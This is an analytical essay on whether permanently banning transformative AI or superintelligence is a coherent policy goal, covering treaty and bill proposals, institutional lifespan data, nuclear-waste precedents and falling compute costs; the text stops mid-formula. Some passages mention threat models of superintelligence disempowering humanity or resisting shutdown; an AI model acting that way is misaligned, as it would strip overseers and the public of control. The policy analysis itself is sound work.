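# Is Permanently Stopping Transformative AI a Coherent Policy Goal?

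## What would it mean to stop AI permanently, and who proposes it?

A permanent stop to artificial intelligence (AI) would mean never building the most powerful forms of the technology. Most people who want some kind of halt fear that companies will soon build machines that are smarter than their makers and that nobody will be able to control. Others worry about mass unemployment, or about the power such machines would give a few firms. The demand reached national politics in 2026, when two members of the United States Congress introduced a bill that included a permanent ban. Supporters' views on how long a ban should last differ much more than their slogans suggest.

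They also differ on what a ban should cover. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The first is defined by its effects and the second by its ability, so AI can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, many narrow systems, each good at one branch of medicine or engineering, might transform the economy even if none of them were superintelligent. Many writers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually for a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks.

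Most proposals target superintelligence or AGI and would allow other forms of transformative AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to block systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He also wants engineers to build strong "Tool AI" to speed up medicine and science. If these tools worked as well as he hopes, they could amount to transformative AI without superintelligence. Permanently stopping transformative AI is therefore a broader goal than most campaigners have. It is also awkward to write into law, because legislators would have to forbid an effect, and in practice they could only forbid the kinds of system that seem likely to produce it.

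### Pause, conditional ban, indefinite ban, permanent ban

Four policies go by the name of "stopping AI":

- A pause is a halt to AI development that its authors mean to be temporary.
- A conditional ban is a ban that its authors would lift once stated conditions hold.
- An indefinite ban has no end date, though its authors may still expect it to end.
- A permanent ban is a ban that its authors want nobody ever to lift.

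The four proposals differ in their intention and written terms, not in how long they last. A halt meant to give humanity time to prepare is a pause even if it lasts three centuries, and a permanent ban that collapses after six years is a failed permanent ban rather than a pause. On the day they begin, all four might look the same, with the same laboratories closed and the same computer chips under guard, which is one reason observers easily mistake supporters of one for supporters of another. Pauses and conditional bans also overlap, because a pause may last until some event occurs. People who call for a pause generally expect that event to occur, whereas a conditional ban leaves open the possibility that its conditions are never met, in which case it would last as long as a permanent one.

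A permanent ban on transformative AI would have to hold for as long as anyone is left who could break it. A fair yardstick is the age of farming, roughly 10,000 years. That is some 400 generations of twenty-five years each, and about forty times as long as industrial machinery has been around. The ban might have to last much longer, since *Homo sapiens* has already existed for some 300,000 years.

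### What a coherent goal requires

The goal "nobody should ever build superintelligence" is logically coherent because it contains no contradiction. But people must also be able to act on a policy goal and defend it, and there are four tests it can fail.

One test of the goal's coherence is whether it fits its supporters' own aims. Suppose someone wants a permanent ban to protect a long and flourishing human future. If only a friendly superintelligence (one that reliably acts for the good of humanity) could secure that future, the ban would defeat their purpose. It would not conflict in this way with the aims of someone who wants human beings to go on doing their own thinking. Whether the ban passes the test therefore depends on the supporter, so people's reasons matter as much as their demands.

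Supporters must also be able to specify who would inspect what, who would punish whom, and how they would adapt when the technology changes. The test is whether anyone can describe institutions and actions that would bring the ban about and keep it in force, without requiring sacrifices its supporters would reject. Governments may be unlikely to agree to a ban, but a goal can be sensible even if it is unlikely to be achieved.

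Then there is the evidence. Write p(t) for the probability that building superintelligence at time t ends in catastrophe, and p* for the highest such probability that people could reasonably accept. To justify a halt today on grounds of danger, one needs only

p(today) > p*.

To justify a permanent ban on the same grounds, one needs

p(t) > p* for every later t,

or else a reason to think that no generation could ever tell when the danger had fallen far enough. A researcher may put p(today) at 20 or 50 per cent, and be right, without having learned anything about the year 2500. Evidence for never restarting is much harder to come by than evidence for stopping. (A supporter whose objection to superintelligence has nothing to do with danger can ignore p(t) altogether, but then needs some other reason that holds for every later t.)

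Last, the people who adopt a ban must be able to justify it to the people it binds. Unlike a short pause, which mostly binds those who adopt it, a permanent ban mostly binds people who do not yet exist. These people had no vote on the ban and may know things about minds and machines that nobody knows now. Those who adopt it owe them reasons they could accept, or should at least explain why their acceptance does not matter.

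A ban that fails one test may still pass the others. A world government with a camera in every room might be able to enforce a ban that no one could justify, and it might be impossible to enforce a ban even if everyone had good reason to want it.

### Bans that leave a way out

The best-known call for a prohibition is conditional. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public. The institute defines superintelligence as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has 71,390 signatures, according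 to the institute's website, including 5,000 gathered through the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI.

The phrase "not lifted before" sets conditions for ending the ban without committing signatories to ending it once those conditions are met. Somebody who hopes that nobody will ever build superintelligence could sign the statement, and so could somebody who hopes to build it in fifteen years. The signatures are therefore evidence of wide support for stopping now, but not for stopping permanently. Bloomberg's reporters read the statement as calling for a ban that ends once developers can deploy the technology safely.

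Proposals for conditional bans like this predate the statement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on AI development that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. It adopts a plan for an international body that would hold back the most powerful systems "until experts and policymakers are confident" that people can develop and deploy them safely.

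Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the writers a newcomer would most expect to want a permanent ban. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They have also drafted a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website. Its parties would agree not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. They define superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The closing article begins, "The Treaty shall be of unlimited duration."

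Yudkowsky and Soares take the phrase "unlimited duration" in their proposed treaty from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The phrase is standard in arms control, and they remark in their notes that such treaties "do not necessarily last forever". Their example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which governments replaced with another agreement in 1994. In the preamble, they describe the danger to prevent as the creation of superintelligence "under present conditions". The parties would hold a review conference every three years. Any state could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and the remaining parties could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if it later worked towards superintelligence. Every party would have to consent to any change to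 the body of the treaty. The ban would therefore be hard to leave or weaken and would have no expiry date, which makes it indefinite under the definitions above.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not want the AI ban they propose to be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website, begins its answer: "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." They expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that some rogue group would get round the ban. They also think that a monitoring regime "shouldn't last forever" even if it could. They guess that holding humanity at its present level would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Even without such control, they would call it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to become whatever they wish and to settle among the stars. The ban is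 meant to give time, preferably for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent humans who could then manage the step to superintelligence. By their own account, then, a permanent ban fails the test of fit with its supporters' aims, though people with different aims need not accept their reasons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit where both men work, later drafted a similar agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The word "Premature" implies that there might be a right time. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other states would join. The parties would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of a threshold that about thirty models had already passed by 2025. They would also monitor smaller runs and restrict research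 that brings superintelligence nearer. They would review the agreement every three years and could change its fundamentals only by consensus on an executive council. MIRI hopes that the agreement would give the world "breathing room", partly for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, which suggests that it does not want to rule out such minds forever.

Aguirre comes nearer to a permanent ban in tone, but he proposes an indefinite one and begins to set out conditions for ending it. He wants "hard caps" on the computation that companies may use to train and run AI systems, and in the summary of his essay he sets no date for lifting them. He argues that superhuman general-purpose AI of the kind now under development would be "inherently uncontrollable", and that once it existed "the human era would be over". He leaves room for a different line of development, writing that "We may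 eventually choose to develop yet more powerful and more sovereign systems", provided that humanity first acquires the scientific understanding and the capacity for government to do it safely, and that humanity as a whole makes the decision.

These distinctions mostly disappear in the press and on placards. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to "act now to prohibit superintelligence" without waiting for another warning shot. "Prohibit" could refer to any of the four policies except, perhaps, a short pause.

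### Who wants it never to end?

The plainest proposal for a permanent ban comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, who on 3 September 2026 called for "a permanent BAN on superintelligence" and an immediate pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office promised a bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, to "permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI" and to work for agreements that would prevent it anywhere in the world. They introduced the bill on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled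 Congress.

The bill from Sanders and Casar illustrates the difference between a permanent ban and a pause because it includes both. According to Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, companies would have to stop work immediately on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. They could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. The ban on superintelligence would have no such end point, and a person who built it could go to prison for up to twenty years. The ban is "permanent" only in the sense that the bill sets no end to it, since any later Congress could repeal it.

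The scope of the permanent ban depends on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also includes any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Stan, who links to the text of the bill, describes the threshold as beating humans in most domains, which is a much higher bar than matching them. A ban that starts at the human level would cover AGI and many of the systems that might prove transformative. It might even cover a product already in use. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president thought might qualify as AGI.

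The ban's permanence also doesn't match the reasons given for it. Sanders speaks of systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar of systems "too powerful to control". If people could someday fully control such systems, that reason would no longer apply, but the ban would remain because it depends on a system's level of ability, whether or not anyone can control it. Sanders may believe that control will never come, or he may say "permanent" mainly to distinguish the ban from the pause beside it. His statements fit either reading. Some of the bill's endorsers are more guarded than its text. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in his statement of support that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely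 wrong", which is a reason not to take the risk but leaves open what to do if the odds improve.

Only the Sanders and Casar bill was explicitly permanent; other moves in 2026 set a condition, named no duration or halted nothing. In March Sanders had drafted the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop builders from starting new data centers "until legislation is enacted" to protect the public. President Trump's September agreement with technology executives was mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. At a November summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, "Not to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Head Topics' *Manifestations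 Stop The AI Race* reported that protesters in San Francisco demanded a U.S.-China treaty banning superintelligence the same month, with rallies planned in about twenty cities.

Outside legislatures, the clearest advocate of a permanent ban is Stop AI, a small protest group that practises civil disobedience. In its written proposal, it asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI", by which it means AGI, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) gives its end goal as a permanent and binding international ban. The group wants every project working towards AGI, including OpenAI, to close. Because AGI is the threshold, its proposed ban comes closer than most to a ban on transformative AI.

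The group's reasons also support a permanent ban better than Sanders's do. Its first reason is the risk of extinction, which better science might one day remove. But it also objects to mass job loss, and a perfectly safe and obedient AGI could put as many people out of work as a dangerous one, or more, since more employers would trust it. The group also holds that human thought "should always remain" foremost, which would justify the ban even if the probability of catastrophe, p(t), fell to zero. This leaves open whether people now may impose such an ideal on everyone who comes after them, but a permanent ban does fit the group's aim.

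The poll that Stop AI cites as evidence of public support does not show that people want a permanent stop. In the poll, conducted by the AI Policy Institute in September 2023, 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulators to "actively prevent AI superintelligence", but the question did not specify for how long. In the same poll, 76 per cent favoured preventing AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities, and someone who only wanted slower development could agree with that.

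Critics of Silicon Valley's hopes for the far future do not necessarily support a permanent ban on AI. The philosopher Émile Torres, among the sharpest of these critics, rejects the vision of a universe full of digital "posthumans" in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* and sees no tragedy if those trillions of beings never exist. Anyone with that view has little to lose from a ban that prevents such a future, but the essay does not call for a permanent one. Torres would take human extinction very seriously but finds no plausible account of how AGI could cause it, and criticises those who would stop AGI at all costs. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, are convinced of the danger but want the kind of future that a permanent ban might rule out.

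## Could any institution keep a ban in force for ten thousand years?

Somebody would have to uphold a permanent ban for as long as anyone could break it. Ten thousand years is about twice as long as people have kept written records, and no state or church has lasted half that long. Any estimate of a ban's prospects is therefore an extrapolation from much shorter periods, and most of the evidence concerns empires, states and written constitutions.

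### How long have institutions lasted?

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied how long ancient empires lasted. The 41 empires in the sample lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Their lifespans followed an exponential distribution, which means that the hazard rate (the chance per year that an empire still standing will fall) was the same at every age. An empire that had stood for three centuries was as likely to fall in the next year as one founded the year before.

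Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210, and an exponential curve again fitted well. The two longest-lived, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in south India, each lasted around 2,000 years.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, reports that among 324 premodern states, the risk of a state's ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. A separate databank of 291 societies gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), whereas a state's risk stops rising, and a few states last a very long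 time.

The disagreement between Arbesman and Scheffer hardly matters over ten thousand years, because both find a roughly constant hazard after the first two centuries. If anything, Scheffer's curve is worse for a lasting ban, because the lower hazard for young states means that older ones face a higher hazard than average.

All these figures depend on what counts as the end of a state. The collection that Scheffer's team used, described in Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, includes complete collapses, but also changes of dynasty in China and Rome's passage from republic to empire. A ban could survive events like those if the new rulers kept the old law. Kemp also left out thirty societies because their dates were too uncertain or they might not qualify as states. Two of them, Elam and Venice, are in Ciliberti's top five. However, *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship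 Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that such collections may favour long-lived states over short-lived ones, in which case the true averages are lower.

Written constitutions resemble a ban more closely than empires do, since they are rules that people adopt deliberately and expect to last. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced the constitutions of nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792, of which governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The conclusion of their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), puts a constitution's life expectancy at 19 years. By 2014 only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had ever lasted 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

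I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) estimates that a constitution's risk of ending peaks at about 27 in 1,000 a year at age fifteen and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. These rates are too low to produce a life expectancy of 19 years, so the two estimates must rest on different measures. The pattern of rising and falling risk is probably more reliable than the exact rates. Even at 20 in 1,000 a year, a fifty-year-old constitution has only about one chance in seven of lasting another century.

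Elkins and colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to leaders who find the rules too burdensome to obey, often during a war or other crisis. Constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend, because a leader can then change a rule instead of discarding the whole document. A permanent ban could likewise let later governments adjust the limits on computer chips or the methods of inspection, but it would not really be permanent if they could also amend the prohibition itself.

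### The odds of reaching ten thousand years

If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that an institution lasts at least T years is

exp(−T / m),

where m is its mean life in years. The formula comes from multiplying the chance of surviving a single year, roughly 1 − 1/m, by itself T times. With a mean life of 220 years the annual risk is less than half a per cent, and an institution has a better than even chance of lasting a century. Over ten thousand years the same annual risk leaves a chance of about 2 in 10^20, roughly that of tossing sixty-five heads in a row. For an even chance of lasting that long, an institution would need a mean life of about 14,400 years.

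| Mean life | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 years (Arbesman's empires) | 63% | 1% | 2 in 10^20 |
| 298 years (Ciliberti's empires) | 71% | 3% | 3 in 10^15 |
| 2,000 years (the age of the longest-lived empires) | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 14,400 years | 99% | 93% | 50% |

Nobody should take 2 in 10^20 literally, because no empire in these samples lasted much more than 2,000 years, far short of 10,000, and the fit is doubtful even for the oldest. If Ciliberti's curve held exactly, the chance that any of the 168 empires would last 2,000 years would be only about one in five, yet two of them reached roughly that age. Very old institutions may be sturdier than the curve implies, or Elam may not have been a single state.

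The formula also treats the mean life as known, but people might learn to build institutions far more durable than any in the past. Suppose someone gives that a 1 per cent chance and thinks such an institution would have a mean life of 100,000 years. They should then put a ban's chance of lasting ten thousand years at nearly 1 per cent, almost all of it from that possibility. The historical record is thus strong evidence that an institution like those of the past would fail, but weak evidence about a far more durable kind. Supporters of a permanent ban need to explain why their institution would be of that kind.

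### What if people can restore a lapsed ban?

Most institutions can recover from an occasional failure. A country that loses its constitution can write another, and the ban on chemical weapons is still in force even though several governments have used them. A ban on superintelligence may not recover from even one failure. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters fear, there may be nobody left to restore the ban. If it is less dangerous than that, its makers could still use it to stop anyone from shutting it down.

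But a ban can lapse without anyone building superintelligence. The builders would need time, money and chips, and a new government might renew the ban before they succeeded. Write q for the chance that somebody builds superintelligence during any one lapse. If lapses are short, independent of each other and m years apart on average, the chance of getting through T years without superintelligence is

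exp(−qT / m).

A lapse every 220 years would mean about 45 lapses in ten thousand years. If q is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through them all is about 63 percent, far higher than 2 in 10^20. The chance falls to about even if q is 1.5 per cent, and to about 1 per cent if q is 10 per cent. The frequency of lapses matters just as much. If the ban lapsed every 19 years, the lifespan Elkins and colleagues estimate for constitutions, a q of 1 per cent would leave about one chance in 200.

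The value of q depends mainly on how long a lapse lasts compared with the time builders need. Suppose they need 20 years, and lapses end at random after four years on average. Fewer than 1 per cent of lapses will then last long enough. If lapses average ten years, 14 per cent will. If builders need only five years, because the chips and expertise survived the ban or because AI has become cheaper to build, 29 per cent of lapses will last long enough even if they average four years. These percentages are upper limits on q, since some lapses might pass without anyone trying to build transformative AI.

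Some institutions have been restored after collapsing, including the Chinese emperorship. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, and that half ended within ten years. The office still lasted more than two thousand years because somebody always claimed the throne again. Restoration was sometimes slow, and after the Han dynasty fell in 220 CE, rival courts divided China for most of the time until 589. If an AI ban lapsed for that long, developers would have more than three centuries to build transformative AI.

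Whatever causes a lapse is also likely to affect what happens during it. Wars and other crises break constitutions, and they would probably break an AI ban too. Governments would be most motivated to build superintelligence, and least inclined to consult anyone about it, during a war, so q would be higher in a typical lapse than at a random moment in peacetime. Each lapse could also leave behind better designs and more trained engineers, which would raise q for the next one. But a lapse that ended in a frightening accident could lower q for the next one if people survived and remembered it.

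The data on lifespans cover single states, but several states would enforce a worldwide ban. If the others could restrain a state that dropped out, the ban would lapse less often than governments fall, unless one shock brought down many governments at once. If they could not, each additional state able to build superintelligence would add another way for the ban to fail.

Uncertainty about q makes the ban more likely to last than the average value of q implies. Suppose that q is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, and that it stays the same in every lapse. The average is about 5 per cent, and putting that into the formula gives a 10 per cent chance of reaching ten thousand years. The correct answer is 48 per cent, because the ban almost always lasts if q is 0.1 per cent. Whether the goal is achievable therefore depends less on how often institutions fail than on how hard it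 would be to build superintelligence when they do.

### Do taboos and religions last longer?

Some rules have outlived every government that enforced them. Nearly every known society condemns sex between parents and children, and that taboo is probably older than writing. Jews have kept dietary laws for well over two thousand years, mostly without a state of their own. Many Buddhist monks follow a code some 2,400 years old, and by custom they gather every two weeks to recite it. None of these rules depended on a single organisation. Parents and teachers pass them on in many places at once, so if one community dies out, others still know them.

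Supporters of a ban could try to create a similar taboo. If people grew up feeling about superintelligence as they do about incest, governments would need fewer inspectors, and citizens would demand the ban's return if it lapsed. Even partial success would lower q and shorten any lapses.

A taboo can stay strong even when some people break it. Courts convict people of incest every year and many Jews eat pork, yet both taboos persist. But a ban on superintelligence could fail because of one laboratory, even if nearly everyone alive sincerely supported it. The rewards for breaking the ban would also be far greater than the pleasure of eating pork.

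Rules can also weaken when people have to give up too much to obey them. For more than a thousand years the Catholic Church condemned lending at interest as usury. As trade grew, theologians allowed more and more exceptions, and by the nineteenth century Church authorities were telling confessors not to trouble people who charged moderate rates. The Church never had to repeal its condemnation of usury, because it had come to mean something narrower by "usury". An AI ban could weaken in the same way, since so much depends on the definition of superintelligence.

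The famous traditions that survived are a small selection of everything people have held sacred. The religion of ancient Egypt lasted some three thousand years and then died out. Even a rule that has held for 2,500 years has lasted only a quarter as long as the ban would need to.

### What do nuclear-waste regulators assume?

Governments already regulate on this timescale in one field, nuclear waste disposal. The United States intends to bury spent nuclear fuel, which contains substances such as neptunium-237 that take more than two million years to lose half their radioactivity. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set general standards that limited releases of radioactive material for 10,000 years. The limits on individual doses initially covered only 1,000 years, according to the Federal Register, but EPA later extended them to 10,000.

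EPA wrote a separate rule in 2001 for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site that Congress had chosen. For 10,000 years, the site could expose a person living nearby to no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year, about a twentieth of what an average American gets from natural sources. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the period was too short, and won on that point in the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004).

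The federal appeals court relied on the National Academy of Sciences for how far ahead regulators should look, because Congress had told EPA to base its standards on the Academy's findings. The Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It considered the site's geology stable enough to assess for about a million years, and it thought the greatest danger might come only after tens or hundreds of thousands of years. EPA had answered that projections that distant were too unreliable to regulate by. In its revised rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), EPA kept the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and added a looser one for the rest of the million.

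A million-year standard for rock and metal is a poor precedent for a permanent ban on AI. The 2001 rule required the Department of Energy to allow for changes in geology, water and climate, but to assume that society, human knowledge and technology would stay the same. Making the same assumption about AI would leave out most of what might break the ban.

Regulators place much less trust in human institutions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiation Protection Programs* (2015) contains EPA's general disposal rules, which do not cover Yucca Mountain. Operators should maintain "active institutional controls", such as restricting access, repairing the site and monitoring it, for as long as is practicable. But section 191.14 forbids them to count on those controls for more than 100 years after disposal when they assess whether the waste will stay isolated. The Code's *Active institutional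 controls* sets the same limit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. The limit makes engineers design a site that would still be safe if the controls ended after 100 years, but it is not a prediction that they will end then.

Planners of nuclear waste repositories also may not assume that later generations will leave a site alone, and must consider people drilling into it by accident. Under EPA guidance reproduced by the Department of Energy (2022), they need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years for sites near sedimentary rock.

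The regulations have changed quickly. A court sent parts of the 1985 standards back to EPA within two years, and the 10,000-year limit for Yucca Mountain lasted three years. In 2010 the Department of Energy moved to withdraw its application to build a repository there. A repository can survive these changes once workers have sealed the tunnels, because it no longer depends on anyone's cooperation.

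An AI ban has no obvious equivalent of a sealed waste tunnel. Engineers can measure how fast water seeps and metal corrodes, but people who want to evade a ban learn from each failed attempt. Under EPA's general rules, planners should also avoid places with minerals, oil or other resources that people might later want to dig up. No one can remove the temptation from AI in that way, because people would break the ban for the wealth, medicine and military power AI might bring. Small failures also matter less with waste. The rules allow up to a one-in-ten chance that releases will exceed the basic limits, and a leak would mostly harm people near the site.

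A ban would need the least enforcement in a world that had lost the means to build superintelligence. Governments could dismantle the most advanced chip factories and destroy the designs, which would also eliminate much of modern computing. However, engineers went from the first electronic computers to present-day AI in about eighty years, and people who knew it was possible might do it faster. Destroying the factories would allow more time to correct each lapse in enforcement before anyone built superintelligence, but somebody would still have to notice the rebuilding and stop it. Machines might take over that job, though a machine that could recognise and prevent forbidden research for ten thousand years might itself be close to what the ban forbids.

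## What would enforcement require as AI becomes cheaper to build?

Developers of the most capable AI systems need many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city, which makes them easy to find. But the cost of building a system of any given ability has been falling fast. Inspectors who need to watch a few dozen sites this decade might eventually have to watch everyone who owns a computer. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that, because of this trend, nobody could hold AI back for more than a few decades without something like a worldwide police state.

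### Barnett's argument

Barnett uses the human brain to estimate how much computation it could eventually take to train a human-level AI. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years (roughly a billion seconds), by which time a person is a competent adult. Barnett infers that engineers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about that many operations, which he estimated in 2023 would cost around $1 million. MIRI's draft agreement caps training runs at 10^24 operations, so if Barnett is right, somebody could one day build human-level AI without exceeding the cap.

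The figure of 10^24 operations is best read as a guess at how little computation human-level AI could eventually need, once people know how to build it well. By 2025, some thirty models had been trained with more than ten times as many operations, and few people thought that any of them matched a competent adult at every kind of intellectual work. The figure also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to find the structure that a newborn's brain starts with.

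Barnett next notes that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips ten times more expensive, they would return to their old price after a little over three halvings, or seven to ten years. Algorithms also improve. Barnett cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which alone would offset a tenfold price rise in two and a half years.

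Finally, any country would have a strong incentive to break the ban, since doing so could make it enormously rich. Barnett points out that governments have failed to get rid of even tax havens, where the gain from defecting is far smaller. He concludes that a lasting ban would need a world government strong enough to stop chip-makers from improving chips and scientists from publishing what most people regard as ordinary research. He says he is unsure of this because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

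### Newer estimates of the trend

Both of Barnett's rates now look slow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, calculates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven, at 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Older figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* give doubling times of 2.3 to 4.4 years.

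The estimates for algorithms have moved much further. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training computation F as

C = k log F + b,

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes, and got 0.168 on average. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Among the models with the best algorithms for their date, whether or not they were the most capable, the figure was nine. These numbers are shaky because everything hangs on k, and across the three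 families the yearly factor ran from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute's technical governance team, measures progress more directly. It picks a level of ability, finds the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The minimum fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages across levels. After weighing other evidence, MIRI settles on about 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training computation. A critic in the comments under the paper objected that the method gives a factor of about 1.2 at one level of ability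 and more than 19,000 at another, and took this as a sign that it is unreliable, but agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year is too low for this kind of progress.

The cost of matching an ability that somebody has already reached, known as "catch-up," falls faster than the cost of advancing the frontier, partly because the follower can train a small model on the output of a large one. If a ban began before anyone had built superintelligence, there would be none to copy. Enforcement would then depend on how fast the cost of building the first one falls. That rate is probably lower than MIRI's figure of 20, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

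A ban on large training runs might also slow progress in algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total under a hundredfold. They argue that most of the rest comes from two changes whose benefits grow with model size. The main one was the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind current chatbots. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and they extrapolate to about 77-fold at the scale of the largest models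 of 2017.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year. If that is the true rate for people who cannot run big experiments, a cap on computation would slow algorithmic progress too. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* calls the extrapolation to 10^23 heroic. Its best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It credits much of this to better training data, some of which people could keep improving under a cap.

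| Progress in | Yearly fall in cost | Time to undo a tenfold price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, Barnett's 2023 rate | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 7 to 10 years |
| Chips only, rate since 2023 | 1.5 times | 6 years |
| Chips, and algorithms at 1.5 times a year | 2.3 times | 3 years |
| Chips, and algorithms at 6 times a year | 9 times | 1 year |
| Chips, and algorithms at 20 times a year | 30 times | 8 months |

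So the case against a ban that only makes AI more expensive is stronger than it was in 2023. But none of these rates would continue under an effective ban on research and chip-making. They come from an industry that spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone, and the ban would be meant to end that spending. The success of a permanent ban would depend on how much progress continued despite it.

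### The long run

If the cost of building superintelligence falls by a share r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor F is

T = ln F / −ln(1 − r),

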